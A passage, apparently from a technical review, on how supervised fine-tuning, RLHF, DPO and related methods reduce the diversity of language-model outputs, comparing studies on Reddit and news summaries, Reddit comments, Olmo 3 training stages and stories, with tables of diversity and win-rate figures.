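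The answers to a question about cactus soil show where the extra length came from. The SFT model recommended a well-drained, sandy soil and gave a pH range. The RLHF model wrote almost the same two sentences, then added unrequested advice on watering and sunlight. The longer answer is just as fluent and arguably more useful, but less focused on soil.

Xu and Zubiaga also tested software that detects machine-written text, including Fast-DetectGPT, which looks for text that is unusually predictable to a language model. Its score is how often it rates a machine-written text as more machine-like than a human one, so chance is 50%. On instruction following, the score rose from 68% for the base model to 80% after SFT and 91% after RLHF. RLHF text may therefore be more predictable, but the detectors also did better on longer text, and the human answers in that test came from a biomedical dataset,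 so they would differ from general answers anyway. On question answering, the score instead fell from 91% for the base model to 89% after SFT and 84% after RLHF.

### Perplexity on human replies

Ahmadian and colleagues used perplexity as a proxy for fluency. They computed how well each tuned model predicted the replies that people had preferred in the test set. Because the tuned models did not write those replies, the score doesn't measure how good the models' own sentences are.

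Perplexity can easily rise without any loss of fluency. Suppose that a prompt has two well-written answers, each a single token, and that people prefer the first 55% of the time. An SFT model that gives each answer half of its probability has a perplexity of 2 on the preferred answers. After tuning at β = 0.05, as calculated earlier, the first answer has 98% of the probability and the second has 2%. The perplexity rises to 6.2 because the model gives so little probability to the second answer, which people still prefer 45% of the time. Every answer the model writes is as fluent as before, so the increase reflects lost variety.

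PPO's perplexity of 40.4 may have a similar explanation, since a model that has learned to stop after 16 tokens would assign low probability to most preferred replies, which are longer. Low perplexity can also mean that a model changed little after SFT, because the researchers had used preferred replies from the same dataset for that stage. Perplexity does not track the win rates either. REINFORCE had the lowest perplexity and won 55% of its comparisons, while DPO, with a perplexity 24% higher, won 62%.

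*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, September 2026) reports perplexities for text from base and instruction-tuned versions of the same models. The researchers wanted models that write like ordinary people, so they gave each version 1,024 Reddit conversations and had it write the next comment in each. Each cell in the table gives the base model's figure first and the tuned model's second.

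| Model | Perplexity of human comments | Perplexity of own comments | Self-BLEU | Self-BERTScore | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 13.2 / 23.2 | 19.3 / 6.9 | 0.01 / 0.05 | 0.48 / 0.53 | 6.4 / 4.8 |
| Mistral, 24B | 10.7 / 13.4 | 17.2 / 10.4 | 0.02 / 0.08 | 0.49 / 0.56 | 6.2 / 5.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 14.7 / 36.8 | 17.9 / 2.9 | 0.01 / 0.17 | 0.48 / 0.61 | 6.5 / 4.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 12.9 / 32.2 | 16.5 / 2.8 | 0.01 / 0.20 | 0.48 / 0.63 | 6.4 / 4.1 |
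| Qwen3, 8B | 14.5 / 129.9 | 23.3 / 3.8 | 0.01 / 0.30 | 0.48 / 0.64 | 6.5 / 3.5 |
| Qwen3, 14B | 13.3 / 86.0 | 21.2 / 3.3 | 0.01 / 0.31 | 0.48 / 0.65 | 6.3 / 3.3 |

The two perplexities moved in opposite directions for every pair, probably because each tuned model concentrated its probability on a narrow range of comments, which left little for the comments people actually wrote. If perplexity measured fluency here, the first column would mean that tuning made Qwen3-14B write much worse, and the second that it made the model write much better. The comments people wrote also aren't always fluent. In one conversation, a video game player misspells "melee" and "frustrated" in a single sentence, and a model might assign such text a low probability because it spells better.

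### Eight comments on one conversation

Each model in the Reddit experiment wrote eight comments for every conversation, so the last three columns measure per-input diversity. Self-BLEU measures how many words and short phrases each comment shares with the other seven, and Self-BERTScore compares the comments by meaning. Higher values on either mean less variety. The maximum Vendi score here is 8.

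The base models' eight comments counted as more than six different ones. After tuning, the count fell to 5.1 for Mistral and 3.3 for Qwen3-14B. Kang and colleagues repeated the experiment with two collections of conversations between people and chatbots and two sets of task-oriented dialogues, such as restaurant bookings. The Vendi score fell in all 30 comparisons across the five datasets. Wording became slightly more varied in at least one case, as tuned Mistral had lower Self-BLEU than its base version on one of the chatbot collections. These figures may understate the loss of variety, because the researchers removed exact duplicates before computing them.

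This fall cannot be attributed to preference fine-tuning alone. The instruction-tuned versions had also been through SFT, and the Qwen3 models had been trained to reason, so comparing the base and tuned versions shows only the combined effect. The prompts also differed. The base models continued the thread, while the tuned models were instructed to imitate a particular Reddit user. Chat models are trained to answer users, and their replies might be more varied in that role.

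Kang and colleagues also had Mistral's base model write several candidate comments and the tuned Qwen3-14B pick one without changing it. The Vendi score was 5.4, compared with 6.2 for the Mistral base model alone and 3.3 for the tuned Qwen model alone. When the tuned Qwen model both wrote and chose, the score was 3.1. Most of the loss of variety therefore came from the tuned model's writing, and using a tuned model to choose reduced variety comparatively little.

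### Similar replies from finished chat models

The most widely discussed evidence of sameness among chat models does not compare them with earlier training stages. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests from real users to more than 70 models, 25 of which they described in detail, and sampled 50 replies per request from each model. They embedded the replies and averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs from the same model. The average exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases.

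Different models also gave similar replies, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Asked for a description of a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two versions of Qwen wrote exactly the same motto for a social media page about wealth and success. Jiang and colleagues list pretraining data, alignment, memorisation and contamination among the possible causes, but they can't distinguish between these because they didn't measure the base and SFT models.

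An average similarity of 0.8 is less extreme than it sounds for replies to the same prompt, because a shared topic and format can make replies look alike even when their ideas differ. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reanalysed replies that the original researchers had shared with them. Pairs that answered the same prompt with different ideas, such as comparing time to a river and to a thief, had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8.

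A model that produced a new idea every time would score only about 0.3 for embedding diversity on such prompts, so a score of 0.2 is a smaller loss than it seems on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of the effect remains under the stricter comparison. Even with a sampling method meant to increase variety, 61% of pairs in the original data exceeded 0.8, two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas.

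Schaeffer and colleagues also disputed the best-known example. Jiang and colleagues had asked language models for a metaphor about time and described two groups of replies, one about rivers and a smaller one about weavers. In the reanalysed data, 90% of replies used a river, 3% used weaving, and the rest used many rarer images. The replies were in a sense even more concentrated than the original description implied. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither team measured how often people would do so if asked. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small online pilot to find out, but discarded it because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

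The rarer images matter because a user may be able to get them by rewording the prompt. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for metaphors on 12 topics, with and without added wording such as a request to avoid the obvious answer. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share of classifiable replies fell from 48% to about 35%. However, the number of different ideas did not change significantly, and many more replies were impossible to classify, so it is uncertain whether variety increased.

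Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 replies and compared them with the scores of six leading reward models. The scores agreed with the ratings noticeably less when the replies were of similar quality. Some of this drop is a statistical effect, since correlations usually fall when the range of quality shrinks. But if a reward model gives different scores to equally good replies, preference training would teach a language model to favour one of them for no good reason, which could make its replies less varied.

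## Supervised training, best-of-N and RLHF compared on the same summaries

Kirk and colleagues trained one base model to summarise the Reddit posts that Stiennon and colleagues had used, and measured the quality and variety of the summaries under SFT, best-of-N and RLHF. This removed most of the other training differences that confound comparisons of finished chat models. Earlier studies had reported that RLHF reduced variety, but in narrow settings and with simple counts of shared words. Kirk and colleagues ran the first systematic test, and measured variety in wording, meaning and logical relations separately.

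### Three ways to produce a summary

The base model was LLaMA with 7 billion parameters. SFT trained it on the posters' own summaries, and RLHF continued from the SFT model with PPO and β = 0.05. The PPO run covered 192,000 summaries, compared with a million in 2020. To save compute, the researchers left the first 80% of the layers unchanged throughout.

Best-of-N used the same reward model as RLHF to choose among 16 summaries that the SFT model wrote at a temperature of 0.7.

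GPT-4 compared the summaries with human-written ones. Best-of-16 had the highest win rate, RLHF came second and SFT last. The order was the same on news articles, which none of the models were trained on.

There is little human evidence for this ranking. GPT-4 agreed with the labellers of the original Reddit comparisons 71.7% of the time, about as often as those labellers agreed with one another, so it was a reasonable judge in general. But Kirk and colleagues checked its verdicts on their own models with only 25 Reddit posts and 25 news articles, each judged by two people. On Reddit, people preferred the RLHF summary to the reference in 48% of judgements and the SFT summary in 40%, a difference of four judgements out of 50. On news, people preferred each model's summary to the reference 30% of the time, while GPT-4 preferred the RLHF summary 24% of the time and the SFT summary 8%. The 2020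 ratings are still much better evidence that people find RLHF summaries better.

### Sixteen summaries of one post

To measure per-input diversity, the researchers sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts at a temperature of 1. They reported LLaMA's scores only in graphs, so the figures here are approximate. EAD, which measures how varied the wording is, fell from about 0.8 after SFT to about 0.4 after RLHF. Embedding diversity fell from 0.4–0.5 to 0.2–0.3. NLI diversity stayed at about 0.90.

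The SFT model's 16 summaries contained about as many different words and phrases as 13 summaries with no shared wording would, and the RLHF model's 16 contained about as many as six would. These are rough estimates, calculated by multiplying EAD by 16, which works because EAD's correction for length hardly matters on a set this small.

Kirk and colleagues also trained five sizes of OPT, an older family of open models, and reported exact scores for these. They trained each size on three different halves of the Reddit data and averaged the results. Each cell in the table gives the SFT score, then the RLHF score.

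| OPT parameters | EAD | Embedding diversity | NLI diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.81 / 0.15 | 0.50 / 0.15 | 0.26 / −1.08 |
| 350 million | 0.80 / 0.15 | 0.46 / 0.12 | 0.20 / −0.96 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.81 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.15 | 0.12 / −1.00 |
| 2.7 billion | 0.80 / 0.16 | 0.45 / 0.13 | 0.09 / −1.07 |
| 6.7 billion | 0.79 / 0.07 | 0.45 / 0.06 | 0.06 / −1.54 |

The loss of diversity is much greater in OPT than in LLaMA. A model that wrote the same 40-token summary 16 times would have an EAD of at most 0.063. The largest OPT model scored 0.07, so it was writing nearly the same summary every time.

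NLI diversity also fell sharply in every OPT model, although it barely changed in LLaMA. The negative OPT scores can't be on the same scale as LLaMA's 0.90, so only comparisons within the table make sense. Even so, the drop in OPT undermines the conclusion that RLHF doesn't affect logical diversity. When 16 summaries are almost identical, each entails the others, so the score falls. LLaMA's summaries probably still differed enough that the classifier found few entailments between their sentences.

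The smallest OPT models also show that diversity can fall without a useful reward. The 125-million-parameter reward model picked the preferred summary 48% of the time and the 350-million-parameter one 50%, no better than guessing. Yet RLHF cut EAD from about 0.8 to 0.15 at both sizes. This fits the formula for the optimum, in which a difference in reward changes the odds between two summaries whether or not it matches people's preferences. A reward model that can't distinguish good summaries from bad ones still gives them different scores, and training shifts probability toward those that happen to score highest.

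### One summary for each of 500 posts

Across-input diversity changed much less. Among the LLaMA models, EAD for one summary per post was about 0.84 to 0.88 with every method, and embedding diversity was about 0.74 to 0.78. RLHF scored slightly lower than SFT on both. Kirk and colleagues considered this the first rigorous demonstration that RLHF makes a model's responses to different prompts more alike.

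A small effect is to be expected here because the posts themselves differ. A model that accurately summarises a landlord dispute and a break-up will use different words for each, even if it summarises a given post the same way every time. The 250-nat model of 2020 described both in the same phrases, but it had moved much further from its starting model than a model does in an ordinary run.

The effect looks even smaller in the OPT results. The table shows embedding diversity across posts, with best-of-N choosing from 64 summaries instead of 16.

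| OPT parameters | SFT | Best-of-64 | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| 350 million | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| 2.7 billion | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| 6.7 billion | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.73 |

RLHF clearly lowered the score in the smallest model but did not lower it in the largest. EAD followed a similar pattern, falling sharply only at 125 million parameters. Yet the largest model wrote nearly the same summary of a post 16 times. A model can therefore lose much of its diversity on a single input with no measurable loss across inputs, and a reader who saw only one summary of each post could not notice this.

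### Is the reward model to blame?

In the LLaMA experiment, best-of-N summaries had across-input EAD and embedding diversity at least as high as the SFT model's, even though they scored above the RLHF summaries in GPT-4 evaluations. If the reward model had scored certain stock phrases highly whatever the post, best-of-N would have selected summaries containing them, and its summaries would have become more alike across posts. Kirk and colleagues concluded that the reward model alone can't explain the fall in across-input diversity under RLHF.

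That conclusion is sound, but the reward model may still be part of the cause. Best-of-16 has a KL divergence from the SFT model of log 16 − 15/16, or about 1.8 nats, while the PPO run reached at least 14 nats. The two methods therefore differ in how strongly they optimise for the reward, as well as in how they use it.

A bias in the reward model can affect far more summaries under RLHF than under best-of-N. Suppose that 1% of the SFT model's summaries contain some stock phrase, and that the phrase adds 0.4 points of reward. Best-of-16 can choose a summary with the phrase only if at least one of the 16 contains it, which happens about 15% of the time. RLHF's optimum with β = 0.05 multiplies the odds of the phrase by e⁸, or nearly 3,000, so the phrase appears in about 97% of summaries.

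Best-of-64 lowered embedding diversity by 0.01 to 0.03 in the OPT models, and at 6.7 billion parameters it scored below RLHF. The methods therefore differ less clearly in OPT than in LLaMA. Comparing them at equal KL divergence or equal average reward would test the role of reinforcement learning more directly.

The main comparison of per-input diversity covers only SFT and RLHF. Including best-of-N would have required generating 256 summaries of each post to get 16 best-of-16 summaries, or 128,000 for the whole set of posts. Best-of-N must narrow the range somewhat, because it discards the lower-scoring summaries, but this experiment didn't measure how much.

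### No clear difference on longer answers

Kirk and colleagues ran the same comparison on instruction following, using LLaMA models that the AlpacaFarm project had trained with SFT and RLHF. The quality ranking changed slightly, with RLHF ahead of best-of-16 and both ahead of SFT. They saw no meaningful differences between the models in initial diversity tests and did not report the scores.

They suspected that the measures were at fault, because these were designed for short outputs such as a single sentence, and answers to instructions are usually much longer. RLHF answers also tend to be longer than SFT answers, and most diversity scores change with length. A sentence encoder has to compress several paragraphs into one vector, which probably captures the topic better than the specific points. Two long answers to the same question would then look alike even if their details were very different.

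Another possible explanation is the difference in training data. The AlpacaFarm SFT model learned from answers by text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model that had already been through preference fine-tuning. If those answers varied little, imitating them would have removed much of the variety before RLHF began. The Reddit SFT model, by contrast, had learned from thousands of people.

Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, returned to this setting with the same base model and instructions, but added safety data to the training. They compared SFT and best-of-16 with four kinds of preference fine-tuning, sampled 16 answers to each prompt, and averaged three diversity measures. The averages were again similar for all the methods, but embedding diversity alone differed more clearly between them, so averaging had hidden part of the variation. This supports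 the view that the null result came partly from the measurement, which makes it weak evidence that RLHF leaves the variety of long answers unchanged.

### A stronger penalty that lowered diversity

Kirk and colleagues trained LLaMA for summarisation with the KL penalty coefficient β set to 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1.0. Larger penalties generally made the summaries worse, and also made them less varied. The drop in quality was expected, but a larger penalty should have increased variety, because it holds the model closer to the SFT model, whose outputs were far more varied.

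The formula for the optimum predicts the opposite. At the optimum, the average reward minus the penalty must be at least as high as the SFT model's average reward, since the SFT model pays no penalty. It follows that

KL(π*‖π_SFT) ≤ (gain in average reward)/β.

In the main run, average reward rose by roughly 2 points. The same gain would allow a divergence from the SFT model of up to 40 nats at β = 0.05, but only 2 nats at β = 1. A model limited to about a seventh of what the SFT model would write could diverge by 2 nats and still produce a great many different summaries. The optimal model at β = 1 should therefore be close to the SFT model in variety. However, the model actually trained at β = 1 was further from the SFT model in variety than the one trained at β = 0.05.

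In other experiments, including the chatbot study by Jaques and colleagues, a penalty preserved variety, so the runs with large penalties probably stopped well short of their optimum. The reason isn't clear from the paper's appendices, but they help in weighing some possible explanations.

Chance is an unlikely explanation. In the OPT experiments, the researchers saw little variation between RLHF runs that differed only in their random seed.

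The training settings are a more likely explanation. Kirk and colleagues tried several learning rates for RLHF and chose the one that gave the highest reward, 1.5 × 10⁻⁵. They appear to have tuned it for β = 0.05 and kept it for the other values. A larger penalty makes the total reward fluctuate more. If the log ratio differs by 5 nats between two summaries, their penalties differ by 0.25 points at β = 0.05. At β = 1 they differ by 5 points, which is more than the whole gain in reward during the main run. The software also rescaled the advantages in each batch to a standard size, so the updates did not automatically shrink when the penalty dominated the advantages.

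The design of the network could have made this worse. Stiennon and colleagues used a separate network to estimate the expected reward, while Kirk and colleagues saved computing by having the estimate share layers with the language model. With shared layers, training to reduce errors in the estimate also changes the layers that produce text. If the loss is the squared error, the part of the loss due to the penalty is up to 400 times as large at β = 1 as at β = 0.05 for the same log ratios.

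Unstable training would explain the poor quality, but it would not obviously explain the low diversity. The low diversity could come from an imbalance between the penalty's two terms, the entropy of the outputs and their probability under the SFT model. If a run raised the probability more successfully than the entropy, the model would end up producing the few summaries most probable under the SFT model, and these could be dull and repetitive.

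The summaries' perplexity under the SFT model could separate the two explanations, but Kirk and colleagues did not report it. It would be unusually low if training had narrowed the output to the most probable summaries, and high if training had damaged the text. Raising β did not recover variety in their set-up, but this is weak evidence that it never can.

### Newer models, tested on news

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) repeated the diversity test with newer models and more training methods in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*. They trained the models on the same Reddit data but measured the diversity of summaries of news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. This difference between the kind of text a model trained on and the kind it has to handle is called domain shift. As before, they sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 inputs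 at a temperature of 1. The diversity scores are all for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters.

Besides PPO and DPO, the study covered three other methods:

- GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) is a form of reinforcement learning that samples several outputs for a prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average.
- KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation) learns from single outputs labelled desirable or undesirable, so it doesn't need pairs.
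- ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation) combines imitation of the preferred output with a term that raises its odds relative to the rejected one. It has no KL penalty and no reference to a starting model.

The table covers models that trained only on Reddit. The win rates are against human-written summaries, with GPT-5-nano as the judge.

| Method | EAD | Embedding diversity | NLI diversity | Win rate, Reddit | Win rate, news |
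|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.86 | 0.46 | 1.08 | 59.6% | 36.1% |
| PPO | 0.63 | 0.21 | 1.07 | 44.3% | 59.7% |
| GRPO | 0.68 | 0.35 | 1.08 | 62.6% | 58.8% |
| DPO | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.95 | 89.9% | 58.1% |
| KTO | 0.76 | 0.41 | 1.07 | 81.1% | 51.1% |
| ORPO | 0.76 | 0.32 | 1.01 | 61.0% | 35.3% |

The PPO row closely matches the earlier LLaMA result. Embedding diversity fell by more than half, EAD by about a quarter, and NLI diversity hardly at all. DPO reduced embedding diversity almost as much, although it involves no reinforcement learning. This weakens the idea that reinforcement learning itself causes the loss of diversity, and is consistent with the fact that DPO and PPO have the same optimum.

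Larger losses in diversity don't always come with larger gains in quality. ORPO lost 30% of the SFT model's embedding diversity but gained almost nothing in quality on Reddit and nothing on news. KTO lost only 11% and gained 21 points on Reddit and 15 on news. PPO lost the most diversity and did worse than SFT on Reddit, which Karouzos and colleagues attributed partly to PPO's unstable training. A model can lose both quality and diversity when training goes badly, as LLaMA did under large penalties.

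KTO's result does not establish that its objective preserves variety, because its learning rate was less than a tenth of DPO's and it may have changed the model less. Karouzos and colleagues did not report each model's KL divergence from its SFT model, which would have allowed a fairer comparison.

### How the model learned about news

Karouzos and colleagues also tried three ways of preparing a model for news. The first was SFT on news articles and their human-written summaries, followed by preference training on Reddit. The second used a mixture of news and Reddit for SFT. The third was pseudo-labelling, in which a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, wrote new summaries of the news articles. The researchers treated these as preferred and the human summaries as rejected, and used these pairs for both SFT and preference training.

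The table gives embedding diversity on news.

| Preparation | SFT | PPO | GRPO | DPO | KTO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit only | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| SFT on news | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| SFT on both | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Pseudo-labelling | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

The preparation often mattered more than the preference method. After SFT on news, all six models scored 0.30 or 0.31. DPO, KTO and ORPO also improved quality very little, raising the share of news comparisons won from the SFT model's 54.9% to between 56% and 57%. GRPO raised it to 63.1% with no loss of diversity.

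The fall from 0.46 to 0.30 is due entirely to SFT on news. Some of the variety it removed may have had little value. With no training on news summaries, the Reddit-only model won just 36% of its comparisons, so its 16 outputs may have differed partly because many were poor.

When training used only Reddit, however, scores varied widely by method, from 0.21 for PPO to 0.41 for KTO. The claim that preparation matters more is strongest for pseudo-labelling, where SFT alone lowered the smaller model's score to 0.07, before any preference training. The larger model had itself been preference fine-tuned, so its summaries were probably already uniform, and the smaller model learned to imitate them. A study that compared only this SFT model with its DPO version would find no loss of diversity from preference fine-tuning, since both score 0.07.

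PPO and GRPO ended with more diversity under pseudo-labelling, at 0.22 and 0.25. Karouzos and colleagues suggested that these methods explore by training on the model's own samples, and that the KL penalty limits how far the model converges on the larger model's templates. The penalty can't be the whole explanation if training started from the pseudo-labelled SFT model, because it would then have held the policy near a model that scored only 0.07.

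Pseudo-labelling also gave the highest win rates on news, including 83.4% with SFT alone. The judge, GPT-5-nano, strongly favoured the larger model's style, choosing its summaries over the human ones in 96.5% of the news pairs checked. The paper compares GPT-5-nano with human judges only on question answering, so it is uncertain whether readers would rate the news summaries as highly.

The pseudo-labelled summaries were fluent but formulaic. Summaries of articles about food trends, a Greek island and video technology in football all began "The article discusses" and went on to say what the author described or the article suggested. This pattern appeared in about 10% of the DPO model's summaries after pseudo-labelling, compared with about 0.2% of human summaries and of summaries from models trained on Reddit. The larger model used the pattern in 10.5% of its summaries, so the smaller model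 reproduced it at almost the same rate. GPT-5-nano judged one summary at a time, so it could not penalise repetition across summaries.

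## Olmo 3: where in training variety is lost

The models that imitated machine-written news summaries had lost most of their variety before preference training began. Earlier studies attributed such losses to different stages. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) identified the reward step for creative tasks, while others identified DPO for stories and SFT for reasoning problems.

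In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos and colleagues measured variety after each training stage in Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The institute released the training data and, unlike most developers, the intermediate versions of its models. The researchers tested 13 versions, each with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks, including summaries, stories, open-ended requests, mathematics and code. They drew 16 outputs for each prompt, usually with 500 prompts per task. They deleted any reasoning before the answer, so the scores describe only the final text.

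### Three routes from one base model

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes three training routes from the base model. One route produces the Think models, which learn to write out their reasoning before they answer. Nearly all of their 2.3 million SFT examples were generated by two larger models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. SFT is followed by DPO on 200,000 preference pairs and then by reinforcement learning.

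The Instruct models answer directly. They go through the same three stages, but their 2.2 million SFT examples come from a wider range of models, including several versions of GPT, and their DPO stage has about 260,000 pairs. Their SFT starts from the Think model that has already been through SFT, because Ettinger and colleagues found that this improved the results.

The six RL-Zero models were trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without SFT or DPO. The rewards were for mathematics, code, following precise instructions, or general chat.

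DPO is the only preference fine-tuning in these routes, and no person judged the answer pairs. For Think, Ettinger and colleagues had Qwen3 models with 32 billion and 0.6 billion parameters answer each prompt, and treated the larger model's answer as preferred. For Instruct, they made many pairs the same way and added others that a GPT model had judged. The experiment can therefore show how DPO affects variety, but it is weak evidence about the effect of human preferences.

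The last stage uses GRPO without a KL penalty. Most of its rewards come from programs that check whether a maths answer is right, code passes its tests, or a reply obeys an instruction such as a word limit. General chat makes up about 20% of the Think prompts and 29% of the Instruct prompts, and another language model scores each answer to these from 0 to 1. This part of the stage resembles RLHF, although that model never compares two outputs.

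### What each stage removed

The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's embedding diversity, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Route | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The 38% loss for Instruct at SFT is the net effect of two rounds of SFT, because the model had already been through Think's. Its diversity fell to 38% of the base model's in the first round, then rose to 62% in the second. DPO lowered it to 39%, removing almost all the diversity that the second round had restored.

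Karouzos and colleagues wrote that SFT reduced diversity more in Think than in Instruct on all 15 tasks, but their scores show two exceptions. These are IFEval, which tests how well models follow precise instructions, and WildBench, a set of real user requests.

Most of the loss of diversity in Think came from imitating two similar teacher models. Extra samples from the same teacher don't seem to help much. The Think data included up to 16 different solutions to a single maths problem, yet SFT removed 64% of the base model's diversity on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

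The partial recovery in Instruct suggests that more varied teachers preserve more variety, and Karouzos and colleagues recommend using them. But the Instruct data also differed in other ways, such as leaving out the reasoning. They acknowledge that retraining a narrowed model on almost any new data might also have widened its outputs.

The relative effects of SFT and DPO may differ in other models. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) examined stories from the previous generation, OLMo 2, using the branching factor, which is roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each point. In the 7-billion-parameter model, SFT lowered it by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter model, SFT lowered it by 14.9% and DPO by 25.6%. Karouzos and colleagues tested just one size of Olmo 3, so their figures can't show whether the stage with the larger effect also changes with size in that model.

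Model size may affect how much variety is lost in SFT in particular. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) reports that SFT often narrows the range of meanings in a model's outputs, and that this narrowing gets worse as models grow.

Sampling settings probably affect the size of the loss too. Karouzos and colleagues sampled every Olmo 3 model at a temperature of 0.6, although the recommended temperature for the base model is 1.0. The base model's average embedding diversity rose from 0.32 to 0.37 under its recommended settings. They tested only the base model this way, so the loss at a temperature of 1.0 is unknown.

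Another study suggests that the loss of variety would still be there. Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, sampled ten replies per prompt from the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 at a temperature of 1.0. They gave a base model nine of the replies and measured how unpredictable the tenth still was, discounting implausible text. The score fell after SFT, again after DPO and again after reinforcement learning.

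### How much of the loss comes from preferences

DPO accounts for about a third of Instruct's total loss of variety but very little of Think's. This is partly because Think had less variety left before DPO, but DPO also removed a smaller fraction of what remained, about 11% compared with 37% for Instruct.

Karouzos and colleagues suggested that once a model's outputs have become less varied, the preferred and rejected answers both resemble what it would already write, so DPO hardly changes it. This explanation is doubtful because Qwen and GPT models, not Olmo, wrote the answers in the pairs. Also, when DPO starts, the tuned model is identical to its reference model, so every log ratio is zero and every pair has the same weight, however little the model's outputs vary.

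The data may be a better explanation. Think's pairs contain long stretches of reasoning, while Instruct's contain only answers. Much of Think's training signal may therefore have gone into text that the researchers deleted before measuring diversity. Since the two DPO stages differ in both data and starting model, the study can't separate these causes. Training each model on the other's pairs would test this more directly.

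It is also unclear how much more diverse Think would have been without DPO. Think already had only a little over a third of the base model's diversity after SFT, and both routes finished at that level.

Lower variety does not always make repeated attempts less useful. The Think model had lower entropy after DPO than after SFT, but Ettinger and colleagues found that it also solved more problems from AIME, a difficult maths competition, when given up to 32 attempts at each.

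The RL-Zero models kept far more variety but improved much less. They solved 50% to 61% of GSM8K problems, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the finished Think model. They may have kept their variety partly because training changed them so little.

Of the four original RL-Zero models, the one trained on general chat is the closest to preference fine-tuning, because language models scored its answers. Averaged over the tasks, it kept about 85% of the base model's diversity, slightly less than any of the others. On Alpaca, a set of open-ended requests, its diversity fell by half, while its answers beat the base model's in 77% of comparisons. The models rewarded for code and for following precise instructions lost nearly as much diversity on Alpaca without such a gain, so the judge's preferences can't be the only reason for the loss.

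### Summaries

The study includes summaries of Reddit posts, of CNN and Daily Mail news articles, and of BBC articles from XSum, a dataset with one-sentence summaries. Each table cell gives embedding diversity, then the win rate against the human-written summary, as judged by GPT-4.1-mini.

| Model | Reddit | CNN/Daily Mail | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.35 / 26% | 0.28 / 48% | 0.45 / 27% |
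| Instruct, after SFT | 0.27 / 72% | 0.22 / 20% | 0.28 / 52% |
| Instruct, after DPO | 0.20 / 70% | 0.08 / 95% | 0.08 / 94% |
| Instruct, finished | 0.21 / 78% | 0.07 / 95% | 0.08 / 95% |
| Think, after SFT | 0.17 / 32% | 0.08 / 97% | 0.09 / 96% |
| Think, after DPO | 0.16 / 28% | 0.06 / 92% | 0.06 / 91% |
| Think, finished | 0.16 / 38% | 0.09 / 98% | 0.09 / 96% |

Karouzos and colleagues wrote that win rates on the two news sets rose from 26–48% for the base model to 83–95% for the tuned models. Their table gives 95–98% for the finished models.

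On news, DPO reduced variety in both Instruct and Think but improved quality only in Instruct. For Instruct, it removed 53% of the base model's diversity on CNN/Daily Mail and 44% on XSum, while win rates rose from 20% and 52% to about 95%. Think had already reached the same win rates, with equally little variety, through SFT alone. DPO then made Think's summaries slightly worse and slightly more alike on all three sets.

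On news, every model in the table with a win rate above 90% has an embedding diversity below 0.1, whichever training stage produced it. This suggests that the judge favours one particular kind of news summary, which a model can learn equally well from examples or preference pairs. The study has no human ratings to help show whether readers favour it too.

On Reddit posts, by contrast, Instruct made nearly all its gain in win rate during SFT, rising from 26% to 72% while its diversity fell by only about a quarter. DPO reduced diversity further without improving the win rate. Think lost more than half of its diversity and still won only 38% of its comparisons.

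Here too, the apparent effect of DPO depends on the starting model. DPO cut the embedding diversity of the Instruct SFT model by 25% on Reddit and by about 70% on XSum, much as Kirk and colleagues found with RLHF. It cut the embedding diversity of the Think SFT model by only 5% on Reddit.

### Stories

The base model produced the most varied text when it wrote stories. Its 16 stories for a prompt had a Vendi score of 6.9, which means they were about as varied as seven completely different stories. Both finished models scored 2.6. GPT-4.1-mini rated the finished models' stories above the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons.

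Most of the loss of variety and most of the rise in win rate happened during SFT. After SFT, the Vendi score was down to 3.2 for Instruct and 2.9 for Think, and their stories won 93% and 97% of comparisons. DPO lowered the score by another 0.3 or 0.4 and raised the win rates by at most four points. The RL-Zero models kept Vendi scores of about 7, but their stories won only around half of their comparisons, which is unsurprising because most of these models were not rewarded for good writing.

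Automatic measures may miss some of the similarity between stories. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* found that emotional arcs and types of opening became less varied even in models trained with methods meant to preserve diversity. Two stories with different characters and settings could have a low similarity score but still open in the same way and build to the same kind of ending.

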